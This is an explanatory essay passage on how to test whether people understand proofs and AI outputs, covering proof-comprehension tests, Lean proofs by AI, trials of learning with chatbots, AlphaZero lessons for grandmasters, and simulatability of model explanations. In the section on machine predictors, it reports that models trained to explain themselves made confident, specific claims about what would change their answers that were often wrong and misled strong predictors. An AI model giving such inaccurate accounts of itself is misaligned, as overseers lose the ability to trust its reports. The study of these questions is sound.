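This works for any list because the product of numbers of the form 4k+1 also has that form. A 4k+3 number is odd and can't be a product of 4k+1 primes alone, so it must have at least one prime factor of the form 4k+3. That factor can't be on the list. 7 can't divide 4 × 7 + 3 because it would also have to divide 3, and 3 can't divide it because 3 would also have to divide 4 × 7.

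The method fails for primes of the form 4k+1. If 5 were the only such prime, the method would give 4 × 5 + 1 = 21, which is 3 × 7. Both factors are new, but both have the form 4k+3. The product of two numbers that are each one less than a multiple of 4 is one more than a multiple of 4, much as (−1) × (−1) = 1. So a 4k+1 number need not have any prime factors of that form.

There are infinitely many 4k+1 primes, but proving it takes a different construction. One such construction is to multiply the listed primes together, square the result, multiply by 4 and add 1. Every prime factor of the resulting number has the form 4k+1. If the list contains only 5, the result is 101, which is prime.

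A reader who only copies steps will say yes to both questions, since they differ by a single digit. Asking only about 4k+3 would therefore have given a false pass. To answer no for 4k+1, the reader has to know what each step was for. In Euclid's proof any new prime will do, but for 4k+1 the new prime must also have that form, and the copied steps don't guarantee it. The tester should still ask for the reason, because a reader may guess that one of the questions is a trick.

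Mejía-Ramos and colleagues use the 4k+3 proof as their example and ask which number would work for primes of the form 6k+5. They warn that students may find the number by matching symbols, changing each 4 to a 6 and the 3 to a 5. To address this, they suggest asking why the number works, or offering one that doesn't and asking why the proof would fail.

Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, asked 98 advanced mathematics students at leading American universities the 6k+5 question. Only 45% of those who had read the proof in its ordinary form answered correctly, as did 38% of those who had read a rearranged version. Yet about half the students had rated their own understanding five out of five. The students couldn't look back at the proof, so some may have answered incorrectly because they had forgotten parts of it.

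### Making the tests, and what they measure

The research team behind the seven aspects went on to make multiple-choice tests for three proofs from a first course on proving. According to the project's entry on Grantome, a website that lists research grants, the team planned to develop the tests as concept inventories are developed, taking the options from students' answers to open questions, in this case from interviews, and using a large trial to decide which items to drop. Finally, the researchers would interview students who took both the open and the multiple-choice versions, to check that the multiple-choice version fairly measured their understanding. In the large trial, 201 students took the test on the first proof, 192 the second and 152 the third.

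This is a lot of work for three proofs. A university can reuse a test on a famous proof every year, but a council would use a test on a particular dam report only once.

The best-documented figures on how such tests behave come from *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (Hodds, Alcock and Inglis, 2014). In that study, 76 mathematics students at Loughborough University took a 14-item test on the 4k+3 proof, with the proof still in view. The test had two items for each aspect. One item was about why the method fails for 4k+1. The test's reliability, meaning how consistently its items rank the same people, was 0.73, where 1 is perfect. Given the spread of scores, one student's result could easily be off by two or three marks out of 28. That is good enough for comparing groups, but rather rough for deciding whether one person understands.

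Hodds and colleagues looked for groups of items that the same students tended to get right, and found a single overall factor rather than seven separate aspects. Two shorter tests with 107 other students gave the same result, with reliabilities of 0.64 and 0.69. Hodds and colleagues conclude that adding the items into one score is reasonable. But the first test, with 76 students and two items per aspect, would reveal only a very clear division between aspects, and Fuller and colleagues' results suggest that performance can differ between aspects in ways a single score would hide. The students who read the rearranged 4k+3 proof did slightly better at choosing a summary than those who read the ordinary one (74% against 67%, which could be chance), but much worse at choosing a worked example (63% against 91%).

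### Better readers and clearer pages

Hodds and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether students could learn to read proofs better. Half of their 76 students spent about 20 minutes on slides about self-explanation, while the other half read about the history of right-angled triangles. Self-explanation means stopping after each line to explain why it follows, using earlier lines or one's own knowledge. The slides warn students not to confuse this with rewording the line or merely saying they understand it.

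The slides give the example of a proof that 3.14 is a rational number, meaning it can be written as a fraction of two whole numbers. The proof is that 3.14 equals 314/100. A good self-explanation adds that 628/200 would have worked too, which shows that the reader has made up a small new case and checked it.

The trained students averaged 18.2 marks out of 28, and the others averaged 14.2. This difference of 0.95 standard deviations would put the average trained student ahead of about 83% of the untrained ones. The trained students also gave about twice as many real explanations while reading, 11.5 against 5.8. In a second experiment, with eye-tracking data from 28 students, the trained readers looked at each spot for longer and moved between lines more often, as mathematicians do. They scored higher too, with 7.6 out of 10 against 5.6.

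The benefit was smaller in an ordinary lecture, where 107 students had 15 minutes with a booklet on either self-explanation or time management. The self-explanation group scored 0.41 standard deviations higher straight afterwards, and 0.35 higher on a different proof 20 days later. Both gains are modest, but large for 15 minutes of work, and the second shows that students could use the skill on a proof they had not yet seen.

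Rewriting the proof has worked less well. In 1983 the mathematician Uri Leron proposed "structured" proofs, which begin with a summary of the main ideas and fill in the details at lower levels. Fuller and colleagues used this format for the rearranged version in their study. On another proof, from calculus, it raised the share of students who recognised a good summary from 63% to 76%. It did not reliably improve answers to questions about justification, transfer or examples for either proof. In interviews, most students complained that structured proofs jumped around. AI systems also often put a summary at the top of a report, and an official who reads it may become better at summarising the report without understanding its reasons any better.

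*Multimedia resources designed to support learning from written proofs* (Roy, Inglis and Alcock, 2017) reports an experiment on "e-Proofs", which show a proof on screen with arrows, highlighting and a recorded explanation of each part. Students liked e-Proofs and said they helped. In the experiment, 21 students studied an e-Proof and 28 studied the same proof on paper. The two groups scored about the same straight afterwards, but two weeks later the e-Proof group had lost 2.8 marks out of 18 and the paper group had lost 1.3.

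The experiment was small, but Alcock had designed the e-Proofs herself and had no obvious reason to want this result. Eye movements in a second study suggested that students put in less effort whenever the recording wasn't playing. Roy and colleagues think the ready-made explanations made it harder for students to organise the material themselves.

This may apply less well to a dam report. Hodds and colleagues point out that proofs are unusually suited to self-explanation, because each claim follows from earlier ones or from agreed results, so a careful reader can work out the missing reasons. An engineering report also depends on measurements and judgement. The official can explain to themselves why loose sand would be a problem, but they have to trust whoever drilled the holes that the ground is clay.

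### When the proof is certain and nobody follows it

People usually study an ordinary proof to check that it is right and to understand why. Computers can now do the checking with proof assistants, which are programs that check proofs written in a formal language. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) explains how this works in Lean, the proof assistant that AI systems mostly use. Lean turns what the person or machine has typed into a single long program, and a small trusted part of Lean called the kernel checks it. Once a proof passes, its correctness is settled, whether or not anyone has followed it.

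*Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026) reports that an AI system, AxiomProver, received a statement in ordinary mathematical language and proved it in Lean without human help. The mathematicians still had to write a proof that people could read. They say their proof doesn't resemble the machine's at first glance. A Lean proof has to spell everything out, while a mathematician can shorten an argument greatly by relying on what readers already know.

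People still have to read the theorem's formal statement to check that it means what mathematicians meant. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) measured this reading for ten Lean proofs that OpenAI released in 2026 and found that it came to 0.263% of the code. The reading is short but hard, because it requires knowing both Lean and the field. A person could do it perfectly and know exactly what the machine had proved without knowing why it is true.

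The logician Jeremy Avigad argues in *Mathematical Understanding* (2026) that understanding consists of abilities. Someone who understands a proof can justify its steps and could also find that proof or others like it. Mathematicians often feel that they have checked a proof line by line without fully understanding it. Avigad quotes Henri Poincaré, who wrote that most people also want to know why the steps "are linked together in one order rather than in another".

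Avigad's example begins with 5 and 13, which are both sums of two squares (4 + 1 and 9 + 4). Their product, 65, is one too (64 + 1). This holds for all such numbers, and a few lines of school algebra prove it:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone can check this by multiplying out the brackets, but it looks like a coincidence. A second proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1. Each has a "norm", a² + b², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms, so the result follows at once.

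A transfer question shows what the second proof adds. If two numbers are each a square plus *twice* a square, such as 3 (1 + 2) and 11 (9 + 2), does their product also have that form? A reader who has understood the second proof can replace i with a square root of −2 and see that the answer is yes, while one who has only checked the algebra has to start again. In this example the product is 33, which is 25 + 8, or 5² plus twice 2².

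On Avigad's account, then, a test of what readers can do with a proof provides the right kind of evidence. The mathematician David Bessis is more concerned with what happens to mathematics if nobody can do anything with the proofs. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he takes as a motto William Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Bessis says his own best theorem is one he never wrote down. The proof felt so obvious that he added the result to his slides for a talk at the last minute, but he had left academia to found a startup and expected to be too busy to write it up. A machine-checked proof that nobody has followed is the opposite case. On this view, formal mathematics may split into a layer that people can follow and a layer of results known to be correct through proofs that no human has understood.

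So far researchers have measured the proofs more than the readers. *Lean Census* (2026) compared Lean code written by AI systems and by people. The AI proofs were longer and stated more intermediate facts, and more of their text was in parts used only once. This might make them harder to learn from, since a reader gets fewer ideas to use elsewhere. But human proofs written for a single purpose had a similar structure, and the study didn't test any readers. Nobody seems to have tested people's comprehension of an AI-written proof yet.

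Such a test would probably have to use a version of the proof in ordinary language, since few people will read thousands of lines of Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) points out that no AI system can yet guarantee a faithful translation between Lean and ordinary language, so the readable proof may contain a mistake even if the Lean proof is correct. A mathematician could then answer every question about the readable version, including the transfer questions, and still not know why the machine's proof works.

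## Do people understand answers they reached with an AI's help?

Nobody seems to have tested readers of AI-written proofs, but several teams have tested people who wrote programs, studied a new subject or did mathematics with an AI's help. In most of these studies, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the AI, then give everyone the same test without it.

What the result shows depends on the test. Suppose people have been working out sums like (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6 with a chatbot. Researchers could test recall by asking for the rule for subtracting fractions. They could set the same task with different numbers, which anyone who remembers the procedure can do. Or they could ask about a new case, such as whether multiplying by a fraction always makes a positive number smaller. It doesn't if the fraction is more than 1, like 5/3, but people who only know the procedure may never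 have thought about that. Most studies so far have tested recall or set the same task with different numbers.

### Fifty-two programmers and an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 people who regularly programmed in Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that prints each passing second while other parts of the program run, and fetching records while handling missing ones. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. Half also had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

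People who had used the assistant averaged about 50%, and the others about 67%. (Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17.) The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 others ran out of time.

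The gap was largest on questions about finding bugs and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is less certain than the overall result, but they plausibly explain it by the errors people ran into during the tasks. The typical person without AI ran into three errors and had to fix them alone, while the typical person with AI ran into one. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding ideas that the quiz tested.

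Only some of the quiz questions tested new cases. One question asks what happens to a parent task when one of its child tasks fails, and anyone who remembers the explanation can answer it. Other questions show a short program and ask when each job starts and ends, or what is wrong with the code. Suppose a program has a two-second job and a three-second job. It finishes after three seconds if it runs them together, or five if it runs them one after the other. To tell which will happen, the reader has to see how the program starts them. This is near transfer, since the program is new but the library and the ideas are the ones people used minutes earlier. The quiz had no questions about other libraries, and Shen and Tamkin did not score the new cases separately. So although people with AI learned less about Trio, it isn't clear how much of the loss was in understanding and how much in memory.

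Even running a fair test was difficult. In two pilot studies, 35% and then about 25% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In another pilot, screen recordings showed people scrolling through the quiz to find answers in the code printed for other questions. Shen and Tamkin switched recruitment platforms and split the quiz over several pages.

They also watched the recordings of the main study and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

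| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

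The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the people without AI. The two people with the highest scores had let the assistant write their code, then asked it questions until they understood the code. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working. Asking questions may have helped them understand, or people who would have understood anyway may have been more likely to ask.

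### Gains, losses and no difference

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that access to ChatGPT helped students learn. They gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic, with or without ChatGPT. All the students then immediately took a five-question test without AI. Those who had been allowed to use ChatGPT scored about 63%, compared with 56% for the others. A week later the scores were about 54% and 50%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

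Some of the gain on the first test may not be real, because more of the students with AI broke the rules. Leaving out those who admitted it cuts the gain from 0.28 standard deviations to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later. The tests asked about facts and main ideas, so they mostly measured recall. The students also wrote a second essay without AI. It was on a different question about the same topic, so it was closer to a new case. Graders rated the AI group's essays 0.24 standard deviations higher, though this difference could also be due to chance.

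*Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024), one of the few studies to measure transfer separately, compared people who revised an essay with help from ChatGPT, a human expert or a checklist. According to Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, of the 117 participants, those who used ChatGPT wrote better essays, but the study detected no difference in learning or transfer. The groups were small, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The ChatGPT group also put less effort into evaluating their own work, the "laziness" of the title.

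*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials that tested people on more problems of the kind they had just done. The researchers recruited 1,222 people online and analysed the results of 1,058. People worked on fractions in the first two trials and answered questions about short texts in the third. The AI group had a chatbot that already had each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

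| Trial | Solved without AI, after having it | Solved by people who never had it |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% |

The first trial exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass this check by asking the chatbot. They excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. In the second trial, everyone took a short test before the chatbot appeared, and the gap was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first.

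People who had lost access to the chatbot also skipped more problems, although in the second trial this difference could be due to chance. Their pay did not depend on right answers, and there was no penalty for skipping. Most of these adults had presumably learned fractions at school and are unlikely to have forgotten them in a quarter of an hour. Some of the lower scores therefore probably came from people giving up, which is weak evidence about what they understood.

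In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) also retested people on the same task. Their 124 participants ordered six objects using five logical clues. In the middle of the experiment, some could give up a small part of their score to have a simulated AI reveal where one object belonged. On the final puzzles, which everyone solved without help, all the groups were equally accurate. But people who had been offered this help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had any. The simulated AI gave answers without reasons, so the experiment can't show what people learn from an AI's explanations.

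The scores AI users earned while they still had help were also misleading. When Wu and colleagues predicted everyone's final results from their middle-phase results, they overestimated how well people who had asked for help would do and underestimated how well the others would do.

The main study in school mathematics is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025). About a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, or without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48%, but on a later exam without AI, the students who had used it scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The version with hints raised practice grades by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam grades.

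| Study | Test without AI | What it mainly measured | Result for people who had had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Quiz on concepts, code and bugs | Recall and near transfer | Lower |
| Contractor and Reyes | Quiz, then a second essay | Recall, then something closer to a new case | Higher at first, less certain after a week |
| *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* | Tests of knowledge and transfer | Recall and new cases | No detectable difference |
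| Liu and colleagues | More problems of the same kind | Same task again | Lower |
| Wu and colleagues | More puzzles of the same kind | Same task again | Equally accurate, slower if help was cheap |
| Bastani and colleagues | Mathematics exam | Mostly the same kind of task | Lower with the ordinary chatbot, no detectable difference with hints |

### Who did the thinking?

The usual explanation for these differences is that people learn when they use AI to help them think, but not when it does the thinking for them. Much of the evidence for this comes from comparing people who chose to use the same tool differently. In the second fractions trial, AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, a week later, students who had used ChatGPT for explanations were still ahead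 of the group without AI, but the few who had used it to write for them were not.

The fractions trial also shows why such comparisons can mislead. The 37 people who had the chatbot but said they never used it solved 89% of the final problems, while people who were never offered it solved 77%. Both groups had practised without AI, so the chatbot can't explain the difference. People who turn down an easy answer are probably more determined, or better at fractions, than the average person. The same may be true of people who ask for hints.

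Random assignment avoids this problem. Bastani and colleagues randomised which version of the chatbot students got, so the difference between versions must be why only one group did worse in the exam. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including this one, that randomly steered people towards different ways of using an AI tool, for example by having it withhold answers or by making people take notes. In four of them, people steered towards doing more of the work themselves did better on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. The other two found no reliable improvement.

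This is fairly good evidence that the design of the tool matters. It is weaker evidence about the effect of doing the thinking yourself because, as Fan points out, nobody has randomised how much of the thinking people do. People can click through hints without taking them in, or check every line of a full answer.

A well-designed tool can apparently improve learning as well as avoid harm. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that students did better in classes where teachers had designed ways for them to use AI. Their scores, mostly from supervised paper exams, were 0.32 standard deviations higher, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.59.

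Prior knowledge may matter too. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues in which patent lawyers drafted documents with or without AI. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than those who hadn't, but more of them did either well or badly. An overseer in an unfamiliar field is more like a junior lawyer, or someone with even less experience.

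The instructions people received could also explain part of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and gave them tickets in a prize draw for right answers. Shen and Tamkin paid programmers a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could. Neither study varied its instructions, so their effect is unknown, but a planning official with a deadline is probably in a situation more like the programmers'.

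### Asking people whether they understand

People overestimate how well they understand things, so asking them whether they understand doesn't work, although it would be much easier than testing them. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the classic experiments on this by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. They had people rate how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. The participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Their ratings dropped once they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for how things work than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

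When people try to explain how a zip works, they find out what they don't know because they have to produce the explanation themselves. An official could just repeat the AI system's four reasons, and might feel as sure as before. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, suggests that AI could also strengthen the illusion because people may believe they know things they can easily look up or ask an AI about.

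People can also underestimate how much they have learned. In 2019 Louis Deslauriers and colleagues compared physics students at Harvard who worked through problems in class with students who heard a polished lecture. The first group learned more but felt they had learned less, perhaps because struggling with a problem feels like failing to understand it. But *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* reported that medical students felt they had learned more from active sessions than from lectures. So a tester can't correct people's ratings by assuming that they always underrate what they learned through hard work.

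People who have had an AI's help are only sometimes right about how well they understand. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who worked without AI reported learning more than those who used it, and their results showed that they had. Several of those with AI regretted not paying more attention, and one admitted to having become "lazy". But Contractor and Reyes's students rated their own knowledge about the same with and without AI, even though the AI group did better on the first test. In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, a small trial published in November 2026, students rated their understanding clearly higher after preparing with a custom chatbot (4.3 out of 5, against 3.9). Their advantage on a later memory test was not statistically significant, but the test was worth only two points, too few to show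 whether the ratings were wrong.

Yao reports that in experiments by Shaw and Nave, people accepted an AI's suggestions with little scrutiny and were more confident even after it had made mistakes. This is the most worrying result for an overseer, because reading the system's reasons may make the official more confident even when the system is wrong about the dam.

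## Can people apply what an AI shows them to cases they have not seen?

An official who has read the AI system's report on the dam may have learned about three things, and each has to be tested with a separate question.

| What the official may understand | A question that tests it |
|---|---|
| The subject | Why is sand under a dam more dangerous than clay? |
| The system's behaviour | Would the system approve this dam if the ground were sand? |
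| The verdict | Which of the four reasons for approving this dam depend on the ground being clay? |

A retired dam engineer could answer the question about sand without having seen the system. A clerk who has filed three hundred of its reports may know that it never approves a dam on sand without knowing why. To answer the question about the four reasons, the official has to see what the report relies on and know something about dams, but only the part that matters here.

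The experiments in which programmers and students learned less after an AI's help tested their understanding of the subject they were working on. The best-known attempt to teach people something that only an AI had learned also concerned a subject, chess. Most studies of how people understand AI systems test whether they can predict the system's behaviour, and very few test whether they understand a verdict it gives.

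### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for ideas that people didn't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

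AlphaZero has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search that plays out many possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers compared the line of play that the search preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. The network represents each position in a line as a long list of numbers (16,384 of them in one of the layers they studied). They looked for a set of weights, v, that gives the positions in the preferred line at least as high a total as those in the rejected one:

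v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

z⁺ and z⁻ are the lists of numbers for the preferred and rejected lines. Suppose each list had only three numbers: 2, 5 and 1 for the preferred line, and 2, 3 and 4 for the rejected one. A weight on the second number alone would work, since 5 is more than 3, but a weight on the third alone would not. Many sets of weights can meet the conditions, so Schut and colleagues choose a set with the smallest total size, which makes most of the weights zero. They call the result a concept. It has no name or description in words, but they can find other positions where the same weights separate the good line from the bad ones, and use those positions as puzzles.

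Most of these concepts are useless for teaching, because they fit only one position or chess players already know them. The researchers looked for ideas AlphaZero had learned late by starting with positions where two versions of it, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters.

The first stage tested whether each concept could be taught. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the finished program on a concept's puzzles. They trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

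The second filter was for novelty. The researchers extracted one set of basic patterns from AlphaZero's games and another from games between grandmasters, and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reproduced it better. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original concepts would pass both filters. A concept that passes is missing from the games people have played, at least as AlphaZero's network represents them. A grandmaster might still have known the idea but never had a chance to use it.

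Each grandmaster then received puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. First they solved the puzzles unaided. Next they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, but without explanation in words. Finally they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The puzzles were randomly assigned to come before or after the lesson, and nobody told the players which ones shared a concept.

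| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | In per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0% to 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33% to 58% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25% to 42% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38% to 47% |

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 out of 16. Either way, that player solved one more puzzle than before.

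One of the puzzles illustrates what players could learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square near the centre, as most strong players would. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further up the board, where Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour provokes the pawn move, which weakens the protection around Black's king. A few moves later, AlphaZero can give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would lose. The player who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before studying it and two afterwards.

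### What the grandmasters' scores can support

In total, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two. If gains and losses were equally likely, there would be at least eight gains among ten changes about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. With eight gains and two losses adding up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, it should be about 0.3 or more. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published figures suggest.

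It is harder to say what caused the improvement. No control group solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines. The players may have learned only that the obvious move was usually wrong, and started looking for strange ones. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely with players who always search for surprising moves. They could have checked by adding final puzzles on a concept the player had not studied. If the player had improved just as much on those, the lesson would have taught a general habit rather than the concept. They did make a comparison of this kind for their machine student, using random positions.

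Scores fell on two concepts, but with four puzzles before and four after, a drop of one puzzle may mean nothing. Schut and colleagues also mention that some puzzles were harder than others, that some concepts may be harder to teach, and that players can overthink. One grandmaster called an idea "hard to spot" even after seeing the solution.

The marking raises a different problem, because a move counted as correct only if AlphaZero chose it. A player who found another good move got no credit, and one who chose AlphaZero's move for a bad reason got full credit. The players wrote down their thoughts, but only their moves were scored. The puzzles therefore tested both knowledge of chess and the ability to predict AlphaZero. This does little harm in chess, where AlphaZero is so much stronger than the players that its move is usually a good guide to the best one. In most fields nobody can assume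 that an AI system's answers are such a good guide, so it matters a great deal whether a test measures knowledge of the subject or the ability to predict the AI.

### Predicting what a system will do

Simulatability is how well a person can predict an AI system's output on inputs they have not seen. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) traces the idea to a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal distinguished two ways to test it. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the system's output and its explanation, then predict what the system would do if the input were changed, such as whether it would still approve a dam if the ground were sand.

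Researchers usually measure how much an explanation helps:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose an official correctly predicts the system's verdict on 14 of 20 new dams without seeing its explanations, and on 17 of 20 with them. The gain is 15 percentage points. An official who gets 19 right without the explanations can gain only 5 points, however good the explanations are.

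In 2023 Yanda Chen and colleagues applied counterfactual simulation to language models that explain their own answers, but they tested people only with the explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) also tested people without them. Participants saw a yes/no question that takes some background knowledge, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the answer a "robot" had given. They had to predict the robot's answer to a slightly different question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car, regardless of what they thought the right answer was. They did this first without the robot's explanation and then with it.

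People predicted better with the explanations, and so did the AI models that Hong and Roth also used as judges. A weaker AI judge gained about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger one about 15, partly because the stronger one had less room to improve. Some of the gain probably came from the judges being more willing to answer. They were allowed to decide that they couldn't tell, and on one set of follow-ups the weaker judge scored only 40.5% without explanations, below the 50% expected from coin-tossing.

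Hong and Roth also watched for judges who just repeated the robot's first answer. A judge who does this passes whenever changing the question doesn't change the robot's answer. As with the question about sand, the remedy is to mix changes that reverse the answer with changes that don't.

An AI system's reports are harder to mark than yes/no answers. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends the method to longer texts. Nobody can predict a whole report word for word, so the method splits the reader's expectations into single pieces of information and checks whether each one appears in the text the model writes.

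### When the predictor is a machine

Testing people is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly have AI models make the predictions instead. The results so far are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five models, from small to very capable, to predict how two others would respond to changed inputs. The two models' ordinary explanations didn't help at all. After the two were trained to give better explanations, their explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones. The trained models made confident, specific claims about what would change their answers, and those claims were often wrong.

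Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that a predictor can do well without using the explanations. Their AI predictors had to say how another model would classify short texts, such as whether it would label a biography as a dentist's, a physician's or a surgeon's. The other model had misclassified half the test cases, so always giving the true label would score 50%. Yet on several sets of texts, predictors given the category names but no explanations or examples scored above 70%. They must therefore have correctly predicted at least 40% of the other model's mistakes, presumably because a biography that misleads one language model often misleads another.

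The content of the explanations made little difference. One method explained the label "dentist" by listing words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed academic words such as "professor" that counted against the label. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, the average score was 71% with either method. Explanations helped more when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

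Hiding the category names behind labels such as "Class 0" stops this shortcut but creates another. The best explanation then simply revealed that Class 0 meant "surgeon", without showing how the model decides. Poché and colleagues recommend testing on more of the model's mistakes, because in those cases knowing the subject and knowing the model lead to different answers.

Predictions by AI models are weak evidence about people, but both can predict a system's verdict from what they already know about the subject. An official who knows that sand is dangerous to build on can predict that a competent system will reject a dam on sand, without having learned anything about the system.

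### From one AI system to another

In *Transferable XAI* (explainable AI), Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) asked whether people who understand one AI system can apply that understanding to a related one. In their first experiment, 400 people each learned about two systems. For some, one system predicted a patient's risk of diabetes and the other the risk of heart disease, both from facts such as age, weight and blood sugar. For others, the systems predicted air pollution, one for fine particles and the other for coarser ones.

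The explanations gave each fact a weight, and people multiplied each fact's value by its weight and added the products to estimate the result. If each year of age above the average adds half a point to the diabetes score, someone ten years older than average gets five extra points. In the researchers' example, age counts 1.6 times as much for heart disease, so the same person would get eight. Body mass index counts about the same for both diseases, while blood sugar counts about a fifth as much for heart disease, and in the opposite direction.

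Everyone saw the weights for the first system. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of four conditions:

- no explanation
- the first system's weights again
- the second system's own weights
- the first system's weights, together with how each one changes

People who saw how the weights change were generally the best at estimating the second system's results and at saying how much more or less each fact mattered there. In a smaller set of interviews, students who had no explanation for the second system often wrongly transferred the first system's weights to it.

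In the second experiment, 222 people worked with two systems that predicted the same outcome from partly different facts, such as height and weight in place of body mass index. An explanation of how the facts correspond helped in the air pollution task. In the health risk task, it made people better at saying how the two systems' facts were related, but they estimated the second system's results no better than people who saw only its weights. One student in the interviews, who had no explanation for the second system, copied the first system's weights line by line, even where a line now held a different fact.

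These are fairly near cases of transfer, because Wang and colleagues chose closely related pairs of systems. They don't expect the method to help someone apply what they learned about house prices to medical diagnosis. They also paid bonuses for accurate answers, so people may make less effort in ordinary use. Participants' ratings were again a poor guide to what they had learned. In the second experiment, people rated the explanations about equally helpful but learned more from some than from others.

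The study's main measure is also limited as evidence about medicine, because people got credit for matching the result of the simplified explanation, not for being right about the patient. That result was close to the AI system's prediction but not identical to it. Wang and colleagues point out that if a system had learned a false connection from bad data, the explanation would pass it on. A doctor might notice the mistake, but someone without medical knowledge would learn it.

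### Knowing what the system will say when it is wrong

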